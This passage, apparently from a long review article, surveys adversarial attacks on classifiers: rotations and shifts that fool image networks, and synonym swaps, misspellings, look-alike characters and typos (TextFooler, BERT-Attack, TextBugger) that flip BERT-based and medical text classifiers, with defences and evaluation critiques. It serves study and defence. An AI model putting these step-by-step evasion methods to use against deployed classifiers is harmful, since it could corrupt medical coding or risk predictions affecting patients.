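| Worst of the grid, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |

Turning the images lowered accuracy more than shifting them on all three datasets. On MNIST, neither change lowered accuracy much on its own, but the two together left about a quarter of the answers correct.

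Shifting an image can fool a classifier even when no part of the image leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues put the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on images in that format. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. When they filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture instead of black, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5.4%, so the black corners weren't the cause either.

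Anyone would notice a 30° turn in a photo of a ship. The limits in this experiment keep the correct label the same, but they don't hide the change. But a close-up of a mole has no right way up, so a viewer would have no reason to find any angle suspicious. The percentages above come from tests on digits and everyday objects, so a mole classifier could do better or worse.

### Why gradients failed and random tries worked

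On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to choose a rotation and shift lowered accuracy about as much as picking one at random. This is surprising because PGD is one of the strongest attacks with pixel noise, where it reaches a similar error score wherever it starts.

To find out what went wrong, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error score for a few images against the angle and the shift. The plots had many peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. The digit plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

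Having only three numbers to adjust seems to make this worse, because it leaves an attacker few ways around a dip. With pixel noise, an attacker who can no longer gain anything by changing one pixel can usually gain something by changing another. But three numbers are also few enough that an attacker can try settings across the whole range.

Ten random tries do well because some images have many settings that fool the classifier. If a fifth of the allowed settings fool it on a given image, ten random tries will hit at least one of them 89% of the time. Most images had a smaller share, but a significant fraction had 20% or more. The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs for ten versions of the image, and doesn't have to adapt later tries to earlier results.

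For many ImageNet photographs, the angles that fooled the classifier were also scattered among angles that didn't, so a network might be right at 10°, wrong at 12° and right again at 14°. This means there is no threshold below which turning is safe, and a tester who checks only 0°, 15° and 30° learns little about the angles in between. The grid's angles are 2° apart, so it has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

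### Training on turned images, and voting

One remedy is to turn and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues found that this raised accuracy under grid search from 26% to 96% on digits, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Accuracy on randomly transformed ImageNet photographs rose by about five percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered ones fell by ten. Training on random changes mostly prepares a network for typical rotations and shifts, not for the worst ones, which an attacker looks for.

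The second remedy is a form of adversarial training that uses the worst-of-10 attack in place of PGD. Before the network learns from an image, the program makes ten random versions, finds the one with the highest error, and trains on that version only. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Training against the full grid would be hundreds of times slower.

The third remedy needs no retraining. The program makes several copies of the incoming image, each randomly turned by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, classifies them, and gives the most common answer. This is a sensible idea because the bad angles are scattered, and the settings near a bad one are often harmless.

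| Training and testing method | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: grid search | ImageNet: unaltered | ImageNet: grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary training, with voting | 80.4% | 7.9% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Random turns and shifts | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training, with voting | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

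The best result on CIFAR-10 was 82%, slightly higher than the table shows. It came from combining voting with worst-of-10 training on a wider range of turns and shifts than the attacker could use. The best result on ImageNet was 56%.

Worst-of-10 training is the most useful of the three remedies. It barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Voting alone was a poor defence, and on digits it lowered accuracy under grid search from 26% to 19%. Even with both remedies, an attacker could still fool the network by turning or shifting many ImageNet photographs that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

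Every angle is equally natural in an image of a mole, so including them all in training has no downside. The ImageNet result suggests a developer shouldn't assume this training is enough without searching for the worst angle.

Training against pixel noise gave no general protection. On CIFAR-10, a network hardened with PGD was 6.0% accurate under grid search, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network. With turns alone it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, at 21.0% versus 24.7%. On digits, the hardened network was far more fragile than the ordinary one. Its accuracy was 1.2% under grid search and 34.1% under shifts alone, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network under shifts alone. Engstrom and colleagues also combined noise with turns and shifts, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

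### How downsampling breaks shift invariance

Shifts can fool a convolutional network even though its design should make them harmless. The network slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. If an object moves one pixel to the right, so do the filters' responses to it. Many networks then average the responses over all positions, and that average should stay the same.

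The trouble comes from downsampling, which networks use to save computation. After some of the filter steps, the network keeps only every second response, or only the largest value in each block. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with one row of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Taking the larger value in each successive pair of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row one place to the left, with the first value moving to the end, gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the pairs then give 1, 1, 1, 1. The input still has the same striped pattern, but the stripes have disappeared from the output and its average has doubled.

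This is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Samples that are too far apart misrepresent fine detail, and the result depends on where the samples fall. A shift is guaranteed to be harmless only if it is a multiple of the network's total downsampling factor. That factor is 60 in InceptionResNetV2, a widely used network, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts (Azulay and Weiss, 2018, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*).

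Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on six ready-made networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They moved each image by one pixel, without searching for a damaging shift, and counted how often the network's answer changed. With ordinary crops of the photographs, two versions of ResNet-50 changed their answer 6% and 14% of the time. When the photographs were shrunk and placed in a black frame, the figures were 20% and 29%.

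Azulay and Weiss argue that training on randomly shifted crops taught the networks to ignore shifts, but only in images like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups of the dog's face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the classification of test photographs that closely resembled training images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones.

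The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur before downsampling. Zhang takes the larger value of every overlapping pair, blurs the result, and only then drops every second value. With this method, the original row in the example above gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75 four times. The two still differ, but by much less, and their averages are equal.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images gave the same answer for two random shifts of an image 88.1% of the time. Blurring raised this to 96.3%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gain was only 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which Zhang had not expected because blurring removes information.

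Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of answers when the photographs appeared at an unfamiliar size. They attribute the remaining errors to the steps after the blur. In one of their examples, blurring and downsampling two shifted copies of a single bright point gives 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step discards every value below 5, as a network's nonlinear steps can, the totals become 0 and 6.

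A network without any downsampling was perfectly shift-invariant on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as a similar network with downsampling. The extra computation makes omitting downsampling impractical for large photographs.

Downsampling probably also explains some of the errors caused by turning an image, since a small turn affects each region roughly like a shift, with a different shift for each region. It can't explain all of them, because a turn also tilts every edge. A filter that responds strongly to vertical edges responds less to slanted ones, so even a network unaffected by shifts could misclassify a turned image.

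### Larger models

Small shifts can still fool models trained on very large datasets. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large models trained on far bigger collections than ImageNet. They imitated tiny camera movements by taking slightly different crops from a larger photograph. An attacker who could choose any one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 6.5% of images and OpenCLIP's for 14.6%. With shifts of nine pixels, the figures were 15.8% and 34.8%.

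Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the models' internal description of around 40% of images, but this figure comes from a much stricter test. They used the description to look up the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and counted a failure whenever the shift changed which picture came first. Two pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar to a third, so a change in the ranking needn't affect a diagnosis or a label. But it does matter to developers who build other programs on these descriptions.

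Their remedy, like voting, works without retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the image, and only the highest-scoring one goes to the classifier. A shifted image contains nearly all the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest. The rule doesn't need to find the object, and even a fixed random filter works. For DINOv2, the remedy cut failures on the strict test from 37.6% to 4.9%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. It addresses only shifts, because turning an image changes the contents of every crop.

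### Bending the image

An attacker can also move each pixel by a different amount. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, give every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement and look for the displacements that minimise

g(x′) + τ · R

Here x′ is the warped image, and g is essentially Carlini and Wagner's measure of how far the classifier is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants. R adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, and the constant τ sets how much R counts. Moving the whole image one pixel to the left adds nothing to R because all the pixels move together, whereas tearing the image apart adds a great deal. The attack therefore tends to produce smooth bending, such as a slightly thicker curve on a digit.

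Gradients work well here, perhaps because the attacker again has thousands of numbers to adjust. The warping attack succeeded on about 99% of images against two CIFAR-10 networks. Against networks hardened with three kinds of adversarial training on pixel noise, it succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, while two noise attacks never exceeded 23%. The comparison is a little uneven because the noise attacks had a fixed limit on the size of their changes, while the warping had only the penalty on roughness.

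Xiao and colleagues tested whether people could see the changes by showing 93 participants pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, an original and its warped version, for two seconds. Participants picked the warped one as more realistic in 47% of 2,740 judgements. Random guessing would give 50%, so people could barely tell them apart.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that spatially transformed attacks tend to rearrange pixels within small regions and leave the overall shape alone, though their name may suggest otherwise. If so, they are more like pixel noise than like a rotation of the whole image. Resistance to these attacks would then be weak evidence of resistance to rotation, and vice versa.

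### Proving that no angle works

Testing a grid of 31 angles leaves infinitely many untested. To prove that none of them fools the classifier, a verifier has to reason about whole ranges of angles at once. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls this intrinsically much harder than verifying robustness to pixel noise. With noise, each pixel value can vary by up to ε, so the set of allowed images is a simple box, whereas when an image is turned, each value follows its own irregular curve as the angle changes.

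One approach is to enclose each curve between two straight lines. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier tool, DeepG, does this. DeepG calculates the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits a line just below those points. The curve might still dip below the line between samples, so the tool also calculates the fastest rate at which the gap between them can change. Suppose the gap is 0.05 in the middle of an interval and can change by at most 0.2 per degree. Within 0.2° of the middle, the gap can't fall below 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, so the line stays below the curve. Within 0.5°, the gap might fall to 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the tool must either lower the line by 0.05 or split the interval into smaller pieces.

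The same procedure gives a line above the curve. The verifier then carries both sets of bounds through the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no angle in the interval can cause an error. The proof can fail even when no angle causes an error, because the lines also enclose many images that no turn could produce.

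DeepG's bounds are tight but slow to compute. Faster tools bound each sine, cosine and averaging step separately, and the looseness adds up. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA replaced DeepG's repeated searches with direct formulas that run on graphics processors. They report that their method is up to 526 times faster with equivalent precision. They aim to verify networks that detect runways during landing, where the danger is an ordinary tilt of the camera rather than an attacker.

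Another approach uses voting to prove that an answer is stable. The classifier takes the most likely answer over many random transformations of the image. If that answer has a big enough lead, a limited further change can't overturn it. This works well for transformations that combine exactly, so that doing one after another equals a single larger one. Turns don't quite combine this way, because turning an image by 10° and then by 5° averages the pixels twice, and the result differs slightly from a single turn of 15°. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) handles this by calculating an upper limit on the interpolation error and requiring a lead large enough to allow for it.

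With this method, Li and colleagues certified that the classifier's answer stays correct under any turn of up to 30° for 30.4% of ImageNet test images. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certificates for the same range of turns on 50% of inputs from Restricted ImageNet, an easier version with fewer classes. Such certificates hold only with high probability, because the program estimates the lead from a random sample.

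The 30.4% is a minimum, so that network's true robust accuracy could be higher. It is not directly comparable with the 61% that Engstrom and colleagues measured under turns alone for a different network, their worst-of-10 network. The 61% is the share of images on which a search of 31 angles found no error, so the true figure could be lower.

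## How can replacing words with synonyms change a classification?

A text classifier learns from its training examples how much each word counts towards each class, and two words with nearly the same meaning can count very differently. An attacker can therefore change the classification by replacing the words that count most towards it with synonyms that count less.

The clinical note in the *Science* figure makes a convenient example, with weights invented for the purpose. Suppose a logistic regression starts from a constant of −1.2, adds a weight for each phrase it finds in the note, and calls the patient high-risk if the probability is above 50%:

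| Wording of the note | Constant | Back complaint | Alcohol | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "back pain", "alcohol abuse" | −1.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| "back pain", "alcohol dependence" | −1.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 | 0.4 | 60% |
| "lumbago", "alcohol abuse" | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 | 0.0 | 50% |
| "lumbago", "alcohol dependence" | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 40% |

Together, the two replacements change the patient's classification from high to low risk. "Lumbago" might have a low weight because the word is old-fashioned and appears in few of the training notes, so the classifier had little chance to learn that it means much the same as "back pain".

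In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so no word has a fixed weight. Replacing a word with a synonym can still change the network's output, but the attacker has to search for the replacements that change the classification.

### Why gradients are not enough

An attacker can use the gradient to decide which way to change each pixel in an image. Words can't be changed gradually like this, because there is nothing halfway between one word and another.

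Before a neural network processes a word, it looks the word up in a table and replaces it with a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. An attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. Suppose the embedding of "pain" begins with 0.80 and 0.30, and following the gradient means lowering the first number and raising the second. A small step gives 0.78 and 0.32. A pixel could take a value like that, but no word in the table has this embedding, and the nearest word is almost certainly still "pain". A much larger step would reach another word, but its meaning might be quite different.

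*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that a reader can see every changed word, whereas image attacks are strong because they change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Replacing every word in a sentence with a near neighbour would also produce very odd English. Attacks on text therefore usually change a few words completely, which makes them more like attacks with an ℓ0 budget than like ordinary pixel noise.

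Trying every combination is hopeless. If each word in a 20-word review has 50 possible replacements, there are about 10³⁴ versions of the review.

### TextFooler, step by step

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) reduced the search to a few hundred queries for a short text. Their method, TextFooler, is a black-box attack that uses only the probabilities the classifier returns.

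TextFooler first measures how much each word matters by deleting it alone, sending the shortened text to the classifier, and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. If the deletion changes the predicted class, it also counts the rise in the new class's probability. In the invented note, deleting "alcohol abuse" lowers the risk from 69% to 43%, while deleting "back pain" lowers it to 48%, so the attack starts with "alcohol abuse". This example treats each phrase as a single word. The real program replaces one word with one word, so it would handle "abuse" by itself and couldn't turn "back pain" into "lumbago". TextFooler doesn't replace very common words such as "the" and "when", because changing them tends to break the grammar.

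Next, TextFooler lists up to 50 replacements for the most important word. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and accepts only words that score above 0.7. With ordinary embeddings, it could accept antonyms, because words that appear in similar sentences, as "good" and "bad" often do, are placed close together. Jin and colleagues therefore used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

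Two filters then shorten the list. The first removes any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the text and removes it if the new version isn't similar enough to the earlier one. To compare the versions, this filter uses a separate program that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers.

Finally, TextFooler tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them change the answer, it picks the one among those that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves on to the next word. In the invented note, "alcohol dependence" lowers the risk to 60%, which isn't enough to change the answer, and "lumbago" then lowers it to 40%.

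The ranking is only a rough guide. It put the alcohol phrase first, although replacing "back pain" changes the score twice as much (0.8 versus 0.4). Deleting a word measures how much the classifier relies on it, but the effect of replacing it also depends on which synonyms are available. Even so, the ranking makes the attack much more effective. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced a classifier's accuracy to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose which ones to replace at random, accuracy was 68.3%.

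The classifier in that test was a version of BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of general text and that developers then train further for particular tasks. These are the results for BERT on five collections, with 1,000 test texts from each:

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
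| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Three or four words change in a one-sentence review and about 13 in a full-length review, so the share of words changed is not tiny. Older types of network were easier to fool. Changing 5.1% of the words in the full-length film reviews cut the accuracy of one older type, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, from 89.8% to 0.3%.

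Fake news was the hardest case for TextFooler. Jin and colleagues found that the attack could easily get a real article classified as fake, but had much more trouble getting a fake one classified as real.

Texts altered to fool one network often failed to fool others. When Jin and colleagues gave film reviews that had fooled one network to two other networks, those two still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. The altered texts were more effective against other networks in a task with very short texts, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The other networks classified 49% to 68% of these correctly.

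### Breeding sentences, and asking a language model

TextFooler never goes back to a word it has already replaced, so an early replacement can stop it from finding a combination that fools the classifier. Alzantot and colleagues' attack, published the year before, avoids this by working on 60 versions of the text at once. It is a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. Each version starts with one replaced word. In every round, the program favours the versions that come closest to fooling the classifier, combines pairs of them by taking each word at random from one or the other, and replaces one more word in each result. A language model helps filter out replacements that don't fit the surrounding words.

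Against an LSTM trained on film reviews, this attack succeeded on 97% of the texts and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simple greedy version that replaced one word at a time succeeded on 52%. In one example, changing "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters" turned a negative classification into a positive one, although the review still plainly condemned the film.

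Both methods start from a fixed list of neighbours for each word, whatever the sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses BERT to generate replacements based on the sentence. BERT was originally trained largely to guess hidden words from their context, so it can propose words that would fit at any position. The attack leaves the original word visible because, if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", the remaining words would give BERT no basis for ranking a word with a similar meaning above "dog".

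Li and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT classifiers:

| Task | Method | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |

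BERT-Attack needed fewer changes and fewer queries than TextFooler for a slightly larger effect. On one film review it succeeded by changing "story" to "plot". (The genetic algorithm's IMDB figure comes from only 50 texts.)

A word that fits the context isn't necessarily a synonym, however. "The film was dull" and "the film was gripping" are equally natural sentences, so BERT may suggest either adjective in place of the other. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms when attacking reviews, but acknowledge that some of the remaining suggestions are antonyms or unrelated words.

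### Does the altered text still mean the same?

An attack's success rate counts every changed answer as a classifier error, even though the new answer may be correct if the replacement changed the text's meaning.

The clinical note has this problem because, until 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence as separate diagnoses, and dependence was generally the more serious one. The correct label might still be the same after the change, since a patient with the more serious diagnosis is presumably at no less risk of misusing opioids. But patients with a recorded dependence may really have had fewer opioid problems in the training data, perhaps because their doctors prescribed more carefully. The lower score would then be a reasonable response to different information. "Back pain" and "lumbago" are much closer in meaning.

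Published attacks have produced far worse replacements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but many people would also read the new phrase as negative.

Morris and colleagues asked human judges to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that a valid attack should average at least 4. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the changes in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Judges who saw a mixture of real and altered one-sentence reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with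 50% for guessing. Some replacements, such as "gargantuan" for "great", are rare enough that a reader could notice them or a program that checks word frequencies could flag them.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. It keeps the same search but requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and it rejects any replacement that introduces a grammatical error. They chose the two thresholds by testing which values people accepted as preserving the meaning. (For the original word threshold, they give 0.5, not the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper.) The effect on BERT classifiers was drastic:

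| Task | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not measured | not measured |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not measured | not measured |

A classifier with 86.0% accuracy on one-sentence reviews would fall to about 77% under the stricter attack, compared with 11.5% under the original one.

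Nearly all of this drop comes from the rules about meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed only the grammar check, the success rate rose by less than two percentage points on every task. When they removed only the word-similarity rule, it rose back to between 53% and 87%. TextFooler had succeeded so often largely because it could use words that weren't really synonyms.

Different rules also explain the apparent gap between TextFooler and the genetic algorithm. Under identical rules, the genetic algorithm was slightly more successful than TextFooler on one-sentence reviews (95.0% versus 91.1% under the loose rules, and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones), though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. A higher success rate in a new paper may therefore reflect looser rules rather than a better attack.

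### What remains of the attacks

Some attacks still succeed under the strict rules. In one, BERT classified a review as negative when it advised readers to skip "the film" and buy the soundtrack, but as positive when "the film" was changed to "the films", although the added "s" did not turn the review into praise. Success on 5% to 15% of texts is far below the original claims, but it can be enough for an attacker who has many texts to choose from and needs only one to get through. TFAdjusted replaces only single words, and Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would withstand careful paraphrases of whole sentences.

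The strict rules are also arguably too demanding, because a text can change in meaning without changing its correct label. A review that calls a film "amusing" instead of "hilarious" is less enthusiastic but still positive. When Jin and colleagues asked people to classify original and altered one-sentence reviews, the two labels agreed 92% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of answers from 20 volunteers matched the original label. For BERT-Attack, people's accuracy fell only from 91% on the original film reviews to 85% on the altered ones. Most of the successful attacks on reviews therefore seem to have caused real errors, even where the new wording had changed the meaning.

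On sentence pairs, however, people's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% after BERT-Attack, so a good part of that attack's success probably came from changing which answer was correct. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" doesn't.

Judges' answers also depend on the question. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether an altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and scored these answers 1, 0.5 and 0. The average for film reviews was 0.91. Morris and colleagues object that two sentences can seem similar just because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, and the scores were much less favourable.

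A clinical note probably resembles the sentence pairs more than the film reviews, because a diagnosis can depend on a single word, while a film review's classification as positive usually depends on its general tone. The strict success rates are therefore the safer guide for medical text, though none of these four studies tested medical text.

### Misspellings and look-alike characters

An attacker can largely avoid the dispute over synonyms by misspelling a word. A reader who sees "alcohol abse" understands it, but many text classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and treat every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. The misspelling then has much the same effect as deleting the word. In the invented note, it would remove the weight of 1.1 and lower the risk from 69% to 43%, whereas "alcohol dependence" still adds 0.7.

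Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, combined four kinds of misspelling with one kind of synonym replacement. For "foolish", the five options look like this:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh |
| Substitute a similar-looking character or a nearby key | fo0lish |
| Replace the word | silly |

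TextBugger tries all five kinds of edit on each important word and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class. An attacker with access to the classifier's parameters finds the important words from gradients, which help locate where to make a change but can't supply the new word. Without the parameters, TextBugger first submits each sentence separately, discards those the classifier assigns to a different class from the whole text, and then tests the words in the remaining sentences.

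Li and colleagues also tried TextBugger on commercial services. They report that its success rate on film reviews was 100% against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, and that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts. They informed the companies, which promised to fix the problem, so the figures describe the services as they were in 2018.

Substituted characters can be much harder to see than a zero in place of an "o". The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, but a computer stores it as a different character. Some characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen. Either kind of character can turn a familiar word into an unknown one without any visible change, unless the program cleans up the text before classifying it.

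Many newer models, including BERT, split a rare word into shorter pieces instead of discarding it. A misspelled word then becomes an unusual series of pieces, which keep some of the information but may have little to do with the original word.

### Typos in a hospital discharge summary

Typing errors are common in hospital notes, so deliberate ones are less noticeable. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) tested whether a few deliberate errors could mislead a program that reads a discharge summary, which describes a patient's hospital stay, and assigns ICD codes. The attack changes the summary's text rather than editing the codes directly.

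They trained a convolutional network on summaries from a Boston hospital to recognise the 50 most common codes in ICD-9, an older edition of the classification. They left out rarer codes because attacking those would have been too easy. A classifier trained on few examples of a code may rely on a handful of keywords, which an attacker could add or remove.

The white-box attack used the gradient to choose a word, generated every typo that inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a character, and kept the most damaging one. Replacement characters had to come from neighbouring keys, to look like accidental typos. The attack then repeated this with another word, up to 30 times. The summaries averaged about 1,400 words, so 30 typos affected just over 2% of the words in an average summary.

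Raja and Tuwani measured the share of the network's five highest-ranked codes that were correct:

| Number of typos | Words chosen at random | Words chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 54.9% |
| 20 | 57.4% | 46.2% |
| 30 | 56.7% | 37.7% |

On average, the attack reduced the number of correct codes from about three out of five to about two. In one summary of a heart bypass operation, all five of the network's codes were correct before the attack. After twenty typos, including "hypertnesion" and "atery", only one was correct, and the five no longer included the code for the bypass.

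Raja and Tuwani suggest that the random column imitates ordinary typing errors. In that version, the attack picked the words at random, but by their description it still chose the most damaging typo for each word. Real typists don't do that, so the network is probably even less sensitive to accidental errors than the results in that column indicate.

The attack sometimes backfired. For one summary, the share of correct codes rose from 40% to 100%, because the attack always applied the best typo it found, even when every option improved the answer. Raja and Tuwani note that an attacker could easily prevent this, which would increase the average damage. But they tested only one network, with full access to its parameters, so their results don't show how well the same typos would work on a coding program whose parameters are secret. They also didn't test whether an attacker could obtain a particular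 code that pays more, since the attack aimed only to make the answers worse.

### Newer models and medical text

More recent tests of medical text have covered larger models and more realistic changes, but they don't all measure whether a classifier's label changes.

*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier that uses the title, abstract and other details of a medical article to predict what kind of study it is, such as a randomised trial or a case report. This task avoids much of the dispute about synonyms, because even a complete change of subject should leave the correct label unchanged. For example, a randomised trial of a treatment for bowel cancer is still a randomised trial if the text says "bladder cancer" instead.

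Ming and colleagues used a medical dictionary to replace diseases, drugs, body parts and similar terms, either with synonyms or with different terms of the same type. In the harshest test, they replaced every such term with a different one and also deleted, inserted or swapped some words at random. The classifier lost 25.4% of the labels it had previously got right. Milder changes caused smaller losses, and synonyms caused smaller losses than different terms did. Random deletions could occasionally remove a word that identifies the type of study, so some of the losses in the harshest test may not be classifier errors.

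The loss fell to 19.9% when Ming and colleagues trained the model differently. They hid the medical terms in half of the training articles behind labels such as "disorder" or "chemical", and penalised the model for retaining information about an article's subject. Accuracy on unaltered articles didn't suffer. Nobody searched for the most damaging replacements in these tests, so a deliberate attacker could probably cause a larger loss. The classifier was also built on SPECTER2, a language model for scientific papers that is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

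*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on medical questions in 15 languages. Its adversarial changes include misspelled medical terms, confusing abbreviations, mixed languages, and irrelevant but plausible medical details. Each model is scored on how similar its answers to the original and altered questions are. This score is only loosely related to attack success, because two correct answers can use different words, and an answer that changes "benign" to "malignant" in an otherwise identical paragraph might still score as very similar.

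A related test in the same study added a risk factor to a question and then explicitly ruled it out, so the answer should have stayed the same. In widely used languages such as English and Spanish, the similarity score was 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini, a general model, and between 0.66 and 0.73 for three models specialised in medicine. Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee stable answers, but the specialised models may also have been smaller or older.

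Some word replacements should change a model's output. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with changes meant to alter the meaning, such as replacing "mild" with "severe", and checked whether the models' summaries for patients changed accordingly. GPT-5-mini, the most faithful of the six models, fully reflected the changes in about 40% of its summaries and partly reflected them in about another 42%. It missed 23.7% of the changes to anatomical terms and 22.3% of the changes to how certain the diagnosis was.

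These are summaries, not classifications, and another language model, GPT-5, produced the scores. It agreed only modestly with two radiologists, though about as well as they agreed with each other. A model that overlooks the difference between "mild" and "severe" could still do very well on a test that uses only synonyms, because it would hardly react to those either. A convincing test of a medical text classifier would need both synonyms and replacements that change the meaning.

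## How can swapping diagnosis codes change a prediction about a patient?

Some programs predict a patient's future health from the diagnosis codes in their record. An attacker can change such a prediction by replacing a few codes with related ones, much as replacing words with synonyms can change a text's classification. But each code records a fact about the patient, so even a closely related code may be false for that patient.

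### How a record becomes input

The program receives the record as a series of visits in date order, V = (v₁, v₂, …, v_T), where each visit is a set of ICD codes. As with words, the program looks up an embedding for each code. One common design averages the embeddings within each visit and passes the averages, in order, to a neural network.

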